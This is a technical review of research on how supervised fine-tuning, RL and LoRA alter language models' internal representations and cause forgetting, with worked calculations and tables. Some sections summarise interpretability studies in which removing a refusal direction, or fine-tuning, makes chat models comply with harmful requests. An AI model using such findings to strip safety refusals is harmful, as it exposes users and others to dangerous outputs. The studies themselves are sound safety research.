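In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Methods that keep sampling from the current model in this way are called on-policy.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning. They compared the fine-tuned models with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbors in both models. At similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning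 had therefore changed how the model represented even text unrelated to the training tasks. The RL models also kept more of their performance on old tasks.

The supervised models learned from answers written by other AI systems, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. This matters because Shenfeld and colleagues propose an explanation based on how far the training answers are from what the model would have written on its own.

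Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and both A and B are correct. On-policy training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer samples A five times as often as B and strengthens both. In the idealized case it removes C and keeps the ratio between the other two, ending at 0.83, 0.17 and 0. A supervised dataset that happens to contain only B pushes the model towards 0, 1 and 0 instead. One can measure the distance from the old probabilities p to the new ones q with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

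KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

The divergence from the starting point is 0.51 after on-policy training and 2.30 after supervised training, although both models are now always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, on-policy training finds the fully correct distribution with the smallest such divergence. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet those assumptions.

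Several experiments support this account. On the science task, an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as standard RL, which also learns from wrong ones. An offline method that used wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. So RL forgot less because it trained on answers the model sampled itself, not because it learned from wrong ones. In a small image task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs. Supervised training on those labels preserved old performance even better than RL did.

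In the same image task, the KL divergence between the original and new outputs, KL(p‖q), predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The size of the change in activations predicted it with an R² of only 0.52 to 0.55. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71. How far a core's activations move is therefore only a rough guide to forgetting, as expected if some changes are harmless rotations and others merge features.

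Later theoretical work limits the claim. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds in a simplified model that supervised training can cause less forgetting than RL if the original output distribution has a single peak. RL was more robust with several peaks, which the paper considers more typical of language models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a linear classifier that has to match both the style and the meaning of its training answers. Fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers even if every training answer is correct. RL avoids this shift in the model, but only with exact gradients and a symmetric starting point.

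### How many weights change?

At first, RL also appeared to leave most weights untouched. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training and found that RL had left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. The table includes DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In these cases, the answers in the pairs were not sampled from the model during training. In the first row, the model generated answers and then learned only from the correct ones.

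| Model and method | Training data close to the model's own outputs? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised on its own correct answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO after supervised training on the same data | yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO without that step | no | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary supervised fine-tuning | no | 6.8% |

The share of weights that change depends on the training data, whichever training method is used. A KL penalty and a limit on the size of each update, both meant to keep a model near its starting point, made little difference. With both, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without them.

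However, much of the apparent stability comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only about two significant digits. Near 0.01, neighboring values are 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00002 to a weight leaves the stored value unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL training with 32-bit numbers, the model performed equally well, but the updates were no longer sparse.

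Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any difference up to 0.00001 as no change. For weights near 0.001, that tolerance is larger than the step between neighboring stored values, so some real changes went uncounted. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test that detects any change in a stored value. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. RL still changed far fewer weights than fine-tuning, but it changed more than half of them in several models. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear.

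Rounding does not explain everything, because the visible changes tend to occur in the same places. In one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in five RL runs with different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, about 58% changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. They then rotated the weights of selected layers in another model without changing its outputs. The overlap in those layers fell to chance, so the locations of the changes depend on the pretrained weights and not only on the task.

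Researchers disagree about which layers RL changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found similarly sparse updates in almost all layers of two models, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most updates fall in the middle layers of 7-billion-parameter models trained with automatically checkable rewards. Engineers can use the sparsity in either case. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only the changed bfloat16 values between the machines that train a model and those that generate its answers, and reports about 100 times less communication.

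The sparsity of the updates does little to protect the parts that read the core. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, each output is a sum of 4,096 products. If 80% of the weights stay the same and the changes are spread evenly, about 820 of the weights used to compute each output still change, so nearly every activation can change. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they can alter a layer's output in almost any direction.

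A better explanation for RL's milder effect on representations comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the amount of direction vᵢ in the input by the strength σᵢ and outputs the result along direction uᵢ. Zhu and colleagues found that RL hardly changed the largest strengths and rotated their directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both substantially. They found this in mathematical reasoning models, tool-using agents and models trained on human preferences. Since the largest terms usually contribute most to a layer's output, their result is consistent with the high similarity in Shenfeld's experiment, though Zhu and colleagues measured weights, not activations.

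### LoRA and intruder dimensions

Because LoRA shifts a layer's output even with the original weights frozen, it can also throw off a reader of that layer. For an input a, the reading of a linear reader with weights w becomes

wᵀW₀a + (α/r)(wᵀB)(Aa)

The first term is the old reading and the second is the error that LoRA introduces. With rank 1, α/r = 2, wᵀB = 0.3 and Aa = 0.5, the reading rises by 0.3, enough to move a score of 0.4 past a threshold of 0.5. The error is zero for every input only if w is perpendicular to every column of B. In a layer with 4,096 outputs and LoRA of rank 8, at least 4,088 independent directions meet this condition, so many possible readers of that layer would be unaffected. Readers of later layers lose this protection because the next frozen matrix and the nonlinear functions carry the change into other directions. Engineers also usually add LoRA to many layers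 at once.

Low rank also affects the kind of change that training makes. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. After LoRA, some of the ten strongest vectors resembled none of the original ones. The paper calls these intruder dimensions. They grew stronger during training, and four variants of LoRA also produced them. Full fine-tuning did not produce them, and neither did LoRA with a very high rank of 2,048 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics.

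A calculation suggests why the rank of an update matters. Suppose an update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a total size of 64, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A rank-1 update of that size has a single direction with strength 64, while one spread equally over all 4,096 directions has a strength of only 1 in each. The rank-1 update's direction is therefore much more likely to exceed the strengths of the original directions and become one of the matrix's main ones.

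This is consistent with Zhu's finding that supervised fine-tuning rotates the main directions, because full fine-tuning can turn existing directions by moderate angles without adding an unrelated one. A reader may fail in either case, but an intruder dimension adds a strong signal that was absent when the reader was trained.

RL seems to need a lower rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which rank-1 LoRA matched full RL training, and they suggest that a small addition is enough because RL already avoids the main directions. They also tested PiSSA, a LoRA variant that deliberately trains the main directions. It brought no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates. Zhu and colleagues ran these tests for only 200 steps and judged them by accuracy, which doesn't show how far the activations moved.

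*SliceFine* (2025) measured activations for a related method that trains small slices of the original matrices. On two tasks of recognizing paraphrases, the activations stayed similar to the original model's up to the last layer, as measured by CKA, even with the largest slices. On classifying sentiment and judging whether sentences are grammatical, the upper layers drifted further as the slices grew. How far the core moves therefore depends on the task as well as on the number of trainable weights.

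## Does fine-tuning change a model's concepts or their use?

A core's activations can change a lot without the core learning new concepts. Fine-tuning could add features the model never had, or it could keep the old features and change when they are active and how later layers use them. If the second account, called the reuse hypothesis, is right, most of what a core encodes survives fine-tuning, and the main changes are in how later parts of the network read it.

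### Counting letters

Early support came from models small enough that researchers could know what the models had learned. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained a small transformer on tasks involving strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter occurs. In one setting, the letter to count was a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly one more time than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding 1.

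The fine-tuned model did well only on strings with this pattern, and its accuracy at counting a's collapsed. But the old ability was still there. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count a's again and got worse at its new task. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the activations.

The small addition that fine-tuning makes to an old ability is called a wrapper. For example, if the old ability f counts the a's in an input x and the wrapper g adds 1, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). The wrapper acts as a new part that reads the output of the old core.

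Retraining on the old task gave weaker support. The model needed about 3,000 steps to count a perfectly again, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had learned to count b first. The gap was much wider when pretraining had included more examples of b. The result also depends on the learning rate. The old count stayed easy to recover at one hundredth of the pretraining rate, but at one tenth, probes became less accurate in the setting where b had been rare.

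Jain and colleagues repeated the test with language models trained on children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, and probes could still detect twists from the activations. After 30 steps of training on twists again, the models wrote twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for a control that had seen no twists in pretraining. But several of the fine-tuned models had never really stopped writing them. The fairest comparison uses the two models whose share of twists had fallen to 12%, the same as the control's. Their shares rose to 56% and 44%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably rests on about 16 stories. That is too few to establish a difference of this size, so the probes are better evidence.

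### Tracking objects in boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, with three fine-tuned versions to see whether they reuse its existing mechanisms. The prompts place seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and end with "Box F contains the", so the next word should be "apple".

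The researchers used path patching to find the parts responsible. They ran the model on a prompt and replaced the signal from one attention head to another part of the network with the corresponding signal from a scrambled prompt. If the probability of the right answer fell, that path mattered. They identified a circuit of 72 heads in the original model this way. They then tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing each other head's output with its average output.

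| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model, % correct | Only the 72 heads, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The original circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, but in the arithmetic models it accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original ones.

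The extra heads appear to do the same work as the old ones. In Llama-7B, some heads pass on the position of the right object in the list, and others use that position to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying activations between prompts. When the activations came from a prompt whose answer was third in the list, the model named the third object in the prompt it was processing. Each group of heads they could identify had the same role in all four models.

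The researchers also gave both models the same prompt and replaced the output of the fetching heads in Llama-7B with the output from an arithmetic model. Llama-7B then matched the arithmetic model's accuracy without any retraining of its later layers. In this task at least, the original later layers could use the changed representations, and the model performed better with them.

The circuit test keeps all the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each block that process each token separately. They make up a large part of the network, and the test does not show how much of the improvement comes from them. Training on arithmetic also put little pressure on the models to develop a new way of tracking boxes. A stronger test of the hypothesis would use a skill that the original model lacks.

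### Feature drift

Later work used SAEs to compare the features themselves. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied the SAEs to the chat versions of those models, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations. Each SAE had 65,536 features and used 100 at a time.

When the input changed from ordinary web text to conversations, with the base model unchanged, the share of activation variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having only a quarter as much training data.

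One explanation could be that base and chat activations are nearly the same, so Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of all tokens in a typical model. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured part of what had changed. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. With 100 active features in each model, that means 18 to 67 were shared.

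Galichin and colleagues describe what they call feature drift, in which fine-tuning keeps a model's features but changes when they are active. Other researchers have found similar cases. For example, Ward and colleagues found that a base model with no reasoning training had a direction linked to backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another.

An SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well even if the model has learned new features. Suppose the SAE's dictionary contains "yellow" as (1, 0) and "round" as (0, 1), and fine-tuning adds a feature for "lemon" at (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can rebuild the new feature perfectly as 0.71 times yellow plus 0.71 times round. Its output would look like a new combination of old concepts even if later layers used "lemon" as a separate concept. An SAE with 65,536 directions can approximate many new directions this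 way.

The causal test concerned refusal, which chat models learn in fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction controls much of this behaviour. They estimated it by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing the direction from a chat model's activations stops most refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

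Galichin and colleagues took the 64 features in the base SAE that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. For comparison, they did the same with the 64 features that responded most strongly in the base model. Only five features were on both lists.

| Direction built from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
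|---|---|---|---|
| 64 features chosen in the chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| 64 features chosen in the base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without any intervention, all answers to the harmful requests were safe. Directions already in the base model's dictionary are therefore enough to control refusal in the chat model. Fine-tuning had changed which of these directions activate on harmful requests, though part of that difference could come from the prompts, which the base model received without the chat format.

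The approximation is also far from complete. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for about 26% of the direction's squared length. The rest could come from other old features or from something new, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

An SAE trained on the base model is poorly suited to finding features that fine-tuning adds, because its dictionary contains only features the base model had. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns one dictionary for both the base and fine-tuned models. This kind of comparison is called model diffing.

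The first step is to run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer and token, a₁ from the base model and a₂ from the fine-tuned one. A single encoder reads both and produces one list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this list. Each feature i has a direction pᵢ in the base model and a direction qᵢ in the fine-tuned one, so the reconstructions are

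â₁ = Σ fᵢpᵢ and â₂ = Σ fᵢqᵢ

plus a constant for each model. Training minimizes both errors together with a penalty that keeps the list sparse:

‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

The last step is to compare the lengths of pᵢ and qᵢ. If the lengths are similar, both models have the feature, and the angle between the vectors shows whether its direction has changed. If pᵢ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

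In work they describe as preliminary, Lindsey and colleagues found that a base model and its fine-tuned version shared most features, while small groups of features belonged to only one of the two. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive to one model tend to be hard to interpret because they are active on many inputs and respond to several unrelated things. Some had a clear meaning, such as the features for using tools and for apologizing that Galichin and colleagues mention.

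The penalty can also make a shared feature look new, as Minder and colleagues showed in 2025. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model, and λ is 0.4. With fᵢ held at 1, the best length for a direction is the feature's strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. The fine-tuned direction gets a length of 0.8 but the base direction gets zero, so the feature appears to be new.

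Training can also split a feature that is equally strong in both models into two entries, one for each model. The penalty adds up the lengths of all active directions, so it is exactly the same for two separate entries as for one shared entry, and training does little to favor the shared one.

The BatchTopK method avoids both problems by replacing the penalty with a limit on the average number of active entries per input in a batch. Short directions are no longer pushed to zero, and a split feature takes up two of the allowed entries instead of one. Using BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues still found features specific to the chat model, including several related to refusal. Fine-tuning therefore seems to add some features, but probably fewer than the original method suggested.

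In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original transformer and fine-tune its dictionary to follow the changes in the model. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so one can see which features changed.

### Similar activations, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) seems at first to contradict the reuse hypothesis. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which already followed instructions, separately on several tasks, with 2,000 training examples per run. The table compares the cosine similarity between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning with the same measure for the latents (feature strengths) computed by an SAE trained before this fine-tuning.

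| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The two measures can disagree this much because activations often have a large component that is the same for almost every input. If an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.99. An SAE can subtract the constant 10 before it computes the latents, which then change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and have a similarity of zero. Many SAEs also set latents below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a latent that would have weakened from 0.51 to 0.49 drops to zero instead.

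Even at a cosine of 0.96, two activations of equal length are 28% of that length apart, which is not a small change. Chopra's results are therefore consistent with feature drift, in which the dictionary stays useful but different features are active. They would count against reuse only if the old dictionary could no longer describe the new activations, and similarity between latents does not measure that. Chopra also did not test whether random changes of the same size would disturb the latents as much, or whether the changed features affected behaviour.

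Chopra draws two further conclusions that have weaker support. The first is that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task, such as features for computer code after training on sentence pairs. At layer 22, these were only four of the ten disturbed features for that task. The second is that training a model to refuse changes early layers more than late ones, based on 30 disturbed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra took the ten most disturbed features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The table shows a much larger change in the latents at layer 22, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

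### What the dictionary leaves out

Finding that fine-tuning adds something outside the old dictionary would be more direct evidence against the hypothesis. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) looked for this by subtracting the activations of Gemma-2-9B from those of the same model with LoRA and passing only the difference through an SAE trained on the original model. The reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the difference, so an SAE that always returned zero would have done better. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors only 0.34 to 0.65 times as large as the differences.

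A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on whole activations can fail to reconstruct the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, even if fine-tuning adds no features. If a feature weakens from 2 to 1, the difference is −1 times its direction, which an SAE can't produce directly because its feature strengths are never negative. The SAE's constants and thresholds cause further errors. A fairer test would reconstruct each model's activations separately and compare the errors, as Galichin and colleagues did.

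Prasanth K also compared the directions in the new and old dictionaries. On average, each new direction had a cosine of 0.07 with its closest match among 16,384 old ones. This is close to chance, because the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.066. The study uses zero as its baseline for random directions, but that is the average for a single pair, not for the best of 16,384. The low similarity could mean that LoRA adds entirely different features. It could also mean that many entries in the new dictionary stayed near their random starting values, since Prasanth K trained it on the differences from only 2,000 texts.

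*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, examines what SAEs leave out by testing whether a detector can tell from a model's activations that a document was in the fine-tuning data. The paper splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder, then trains a detector on each part. Detectors did worse on the reconstruction than on the remainder in all ten combinations of model and SAE. In the experiments with Pythia, a family of open language models, the remainder contained much of the signal that the reconstruction had lost. Differences in text length, activation size and word choice did not explain the pattern.

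Fine-tuning therefore leaves traces that an SAE largely misses, so a small reconstruction error does not prove that nothing new is there. But a trace of one document need not be a new concept, because slight changes spread over many directions could reveal that a model has seen the document without adding any new feature. This result limits what SAEs can establish about reuse, but it does not refute the hypothesis.

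### Different ways to produce a refusal

The training method can also change how a model uses its features. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, using three methods for each. The methods were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

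In every model, each method produced a different refusal direction, though the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. The components that affected refusal also differed. Nguyen and colleagues measured each component's effect by copying activations between harmful and harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest effect after ordinary fine-tuning came from an attention head that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from an MLP that promoted refusal, and after ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs.

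Some of these differences may not be due to the methods. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. All the runs shared one random seed, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same method would differ. On 18 of 256 harmless prompts, the same ORPO model refused in one evaluation and complied in the next.

Even if the methods do cause the differences, the models may be using the same concepts. If each feature i keeps its direction vᵢ, the refusal direction is

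r = Σ cᵢvᵢ

where cᵢ is the difference in the feature's average strength between harmful and harmless requests. With two features at right angles, one training method could give strengths of 1 and 0.5 and another 0.5 and 1. The two refusal directions would then have a cosine of only 0.8, although both consist of the same two features. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the features, so their results show that training affects how a model arrives at a refusal but not whether it has acquired new concepts. They also found that activations in the first layer affected refusal in all but one of the trained models, which they take as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining.

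Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models can encode harmfulness and refusal in different directions. When they pushed activations along the harmfulness direction, models treated harmless requests as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction usually produced refusals without changing whether the models treated the request as harmful. When they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the internal signal for harmfulness barely changed. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but that distinction no longer led to a refusal.

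## Is forgetting a loss of the representation or of its reader?

When a network learns a new task, it often gets much worse at the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually credit McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with discovering it. The two classic remedies are replay, which needs stored examples from the old tasks, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights instead of storing examples. Under EWC, moving a weight with an importance of 100 by 0.1 incurs the same penalty as moving a weight with an importance of 1 by 1.

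A network's accuracy on an old task can drop because the core has lost the information or because the head has stopped reading it correctly. The chat models that still recognized harmful requests but no longer refused them are an example of the second cause. Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, have tried to measure how much each cause contributes.

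### Deep and shallow forgetting

Lanzillotta and colleagues compare the network's own accuracy with that of a new linear probe. A_ij is the network's accuracy on task j after it has finished training on task i. A*_ij is the accuracy of a new linear probe trained on the data of task j, with the core frozen as it was after task i. Shallow forgetting is A_jj − A_ij, and deep forgetting is A*_jj − A*_ij.

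Suppose the network's own accuracy on the first task falls from 90% to 40%, while the probe's accuracy falls from 92% to 85%. Shallow forgetting is 50 points and deep forgetting is 7, and a new linear head would bring accuracy back to about 85%. Shallow forgetting measured this way includes damage to the core, because that damage also lowers the network's own accuracy.

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks on sequences of ten tasks from three image datasets: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. Two of the cores started from random weights and two were pretrained on ImageNet. The buffer held the same percentage of each old task's data, which they varied from zero to 100. A small buffer kept the old classes largely separable by a probe. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between shallow and deep forgetting closed only when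 the buffer held nearly all the old data. Three other replay-based methods produced the same kind of gap on CIFAR-100. The pretrained cores had almost no deep forgetting, even with very small buffers.

The size of the gap depends on how the tasks share a head. In task-incremental learning, each task has its own head and the network is told which task each input belongs to. In class-incremental learning, one head covers all the classes, and each task adds new classes. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the kind of input changes. The table gives forgetting in percentage points for a variant of the CIFAR-100 experiment with four tasks and a 5% buffer.

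| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

Deep forgetting is substantial in this variant. The researchers passed the representation of 100 classes through a layer with only ten dimensions, which probably made the features harder to preserve. The results suggest that a small buffer protects the core well only if the core has spare capacity.

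### Why the head fails when the features survive

If training continues long after a classifier fits its training data, the last layer's representations tend to settle into a pattern known as neural collapse. The representations of each class's training examples move towards their mean. The class means end up equally far from their common center and as far apart as possible, so with three classes they are 120 degrees apart around it. The head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.

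Lanzillotta and colleagues found that smaller buffers lead to stronger collapse. The few stored examples of an old class shrink almost to a point, while the examples outside the buffer remain spread out. This leaves the head underdetermined, meaning many heads classify all the stored examples correctly but only some also work on the rest.

For example, suppose the stored cats have collapsed to (1, 0) and the stored dogs to (−1, 0). Other cats lie anywhere between (1, −2) and (1, 2), and other dogs between (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). A head with weights (1, 0) that outputs "cat" for positive scores classifies all of them correctly. A head with weights (1, −1) also classifies the stored examples correctly, but it gives a cat at (1, 2) a score of −1 and misclassifies it as a dog. Replay can't correct the second weight because the stored examples all have a second coordinate of zero, which makes the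 gradient for that weight zero. Training a probe on all the old data does correct it.

The probe therefore has an advantage over the network's own head, which gets old data only from the buffer. Low deep forgetting means the old classes are still separable, but an engineer who kept only 1% of the old data may not be able to find the head that separates them.

Lanzillotta and colleagues built classifiers for Tiny ImageNet directly from the mean and spread of each class to find out what information the buffer lacks. Accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced the true spread with an equal spread in all directions. It dropped further when they also used the buffer's means, which lie too far from the center. A classifier that took both the means and the spread from the buffer did worse than the network's own head. The researchers suggest that correcting these two distortions could reduce shallow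 forgetting without a larger buffer, but leave the method to future work.

In their analysis of training without replay, the network treats the old classes much like classes it has never seen soon after the switch to a new task, and the old classes' means have almost no component in the directions that separate the new classes. The signal that still separates the old classes lies in other directions, where training on the new task changes it only through weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step. According to the theory, weight decay multiplies this signal by 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the CIFAR-100 settings of 0.1 and 0.0001, the factor is 0.99999, so 37% of the signal remains after 100,000 steps. But weight decay also limits the growth of the new classes' representations, which would otherwise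 add noise to the old ones, so it can either speed up or slow down deep forgetting.

Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that with any replay at all, the separation between old classes does not shrink to zero, but this guarantee is weak for small buffers. They model an old class as a mixture in which a share π behaves like a fully trained class and the rest like an unseen one. The signal-to-noise ratio then settles at a level proportional to (π/(1 − π))², which is 1 for π = 0.5 but only 0.012 for π = 0.1. The proof also covers only the limit of very long training, not the first steps on a new task, when much of the forgetting probably begins.

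### Forgetting individual features

Class means don't reveal what happens to single features. For this, Masip and colleagues use a model small enough to analyze, which they call the feature-reader model:

ŷ = w·(f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input, φᵢ is the vector that encodes it, and w is a linear reader. Training adjusts both the feature vectors and the reader, and each new task brings a new reader.

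If a feature vector rotates towards another, the two overlap more, and if it gets shorter, the feature fades. Either change can also cause readout misalignment. Masip and colleagues measure overlap and fading with a feature's allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all the features, including i. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, each has capacity 1/(1 + cos²θ). This is 1 at 90 degrees, 0.8 at 60 degrees and 0.5 when the vectors coincide. Fading lowers a feature's capacity only if it overlaps with other features. If one of two vectors at 60 degrees shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. At 90 degrees, the shrinking vector's capacity would stay at 1 until the feature disappeared.

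Masip and colleagues' claim that later layers cannot recover lost capacity is too strict when a layer has at least as many dimensions as features. If two feature vectors are 60 degrees apart, a retrained linear reader can still read one and cancel the other exactly, using a readout vector of length 1.15. The distinction between the features is lost only when their vectors coincide, yet the capacity is then still 0.5. Capacity is therefore better understood as a measure of interference between features than as the share of information that survives.

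The model makes it possible to calculate how a new task affects an old feature. With squared error and a learning rate of η, one training step changes the feature vector by

Δφᵢ = −η × (average of error × fᵢ) × w

where the error is the prediction minus the target and w is the new task's reader. In the best case, the old feature never occurs in the new task. Then fᵢ is always zero and the vector doesn't move, although weight decay can still make it fade. The worst case is a feature that occurs in both tasks but points to opposite answers.

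Suppose "yellow" has the vector (1, 0) and the old reader is also (1, 0). The target for yellow objects was 1 in the old task and is −1 in the new one. The new reader starts at (0.6, 0.8) and predicts 0.6, so the error is 1.6. A step with η = 0.1 moves yellow to (0.90, −0.13), and the old reader now returns 0.90 instead of 1. If the new reader had started at (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, this step would not have changed the old reading.

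Adding readers makes old features less likely to escape disturbance in this way. Each new reader moves the features along its own direction, so with m dimensions and p readers, as few as m − p directions remain undisturbed. Masip and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with five tasks in sequence, where more readers per task led to more overlap, fading and forgetting. Adding layers to the core had a similar effect, even though the layers were linear and did not let the network compute anything new. When the tasks used separate features, deeper cores lost little capacity but forgetting still occurred, apparently because the feature vectors grew and the old readers no longer matched them.

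The simulations did not include the worst case, in which the old features point the opposite way from the new answers. In the harshest setting they did include, every feature was active in every task, but the old features were irrelevant to the new answers. This still caused much more forgetting than separate features did. Tasks of medium similarity are likely to share features but use them differently, which may also help explain why they often interfere more than tasks that are nearly identical or entirely different.

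When all classes share a head, the target for every old class is zero while the network trains on new classes. Training therefore also pushes any feature that occurs in the new images away from the readers of the old classes. This fits the larger gap between deep and shallow forgetting that Lanzillotta and colleagues found with shared heads.

Masip and colleagues also studied a real network, a vision transformer trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five pairs, with a separate head for each pair. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several models. Accuracy on each pair dropped as training went on. The directions of the most important features overlapped barely more than before, but their vectors became shorter.

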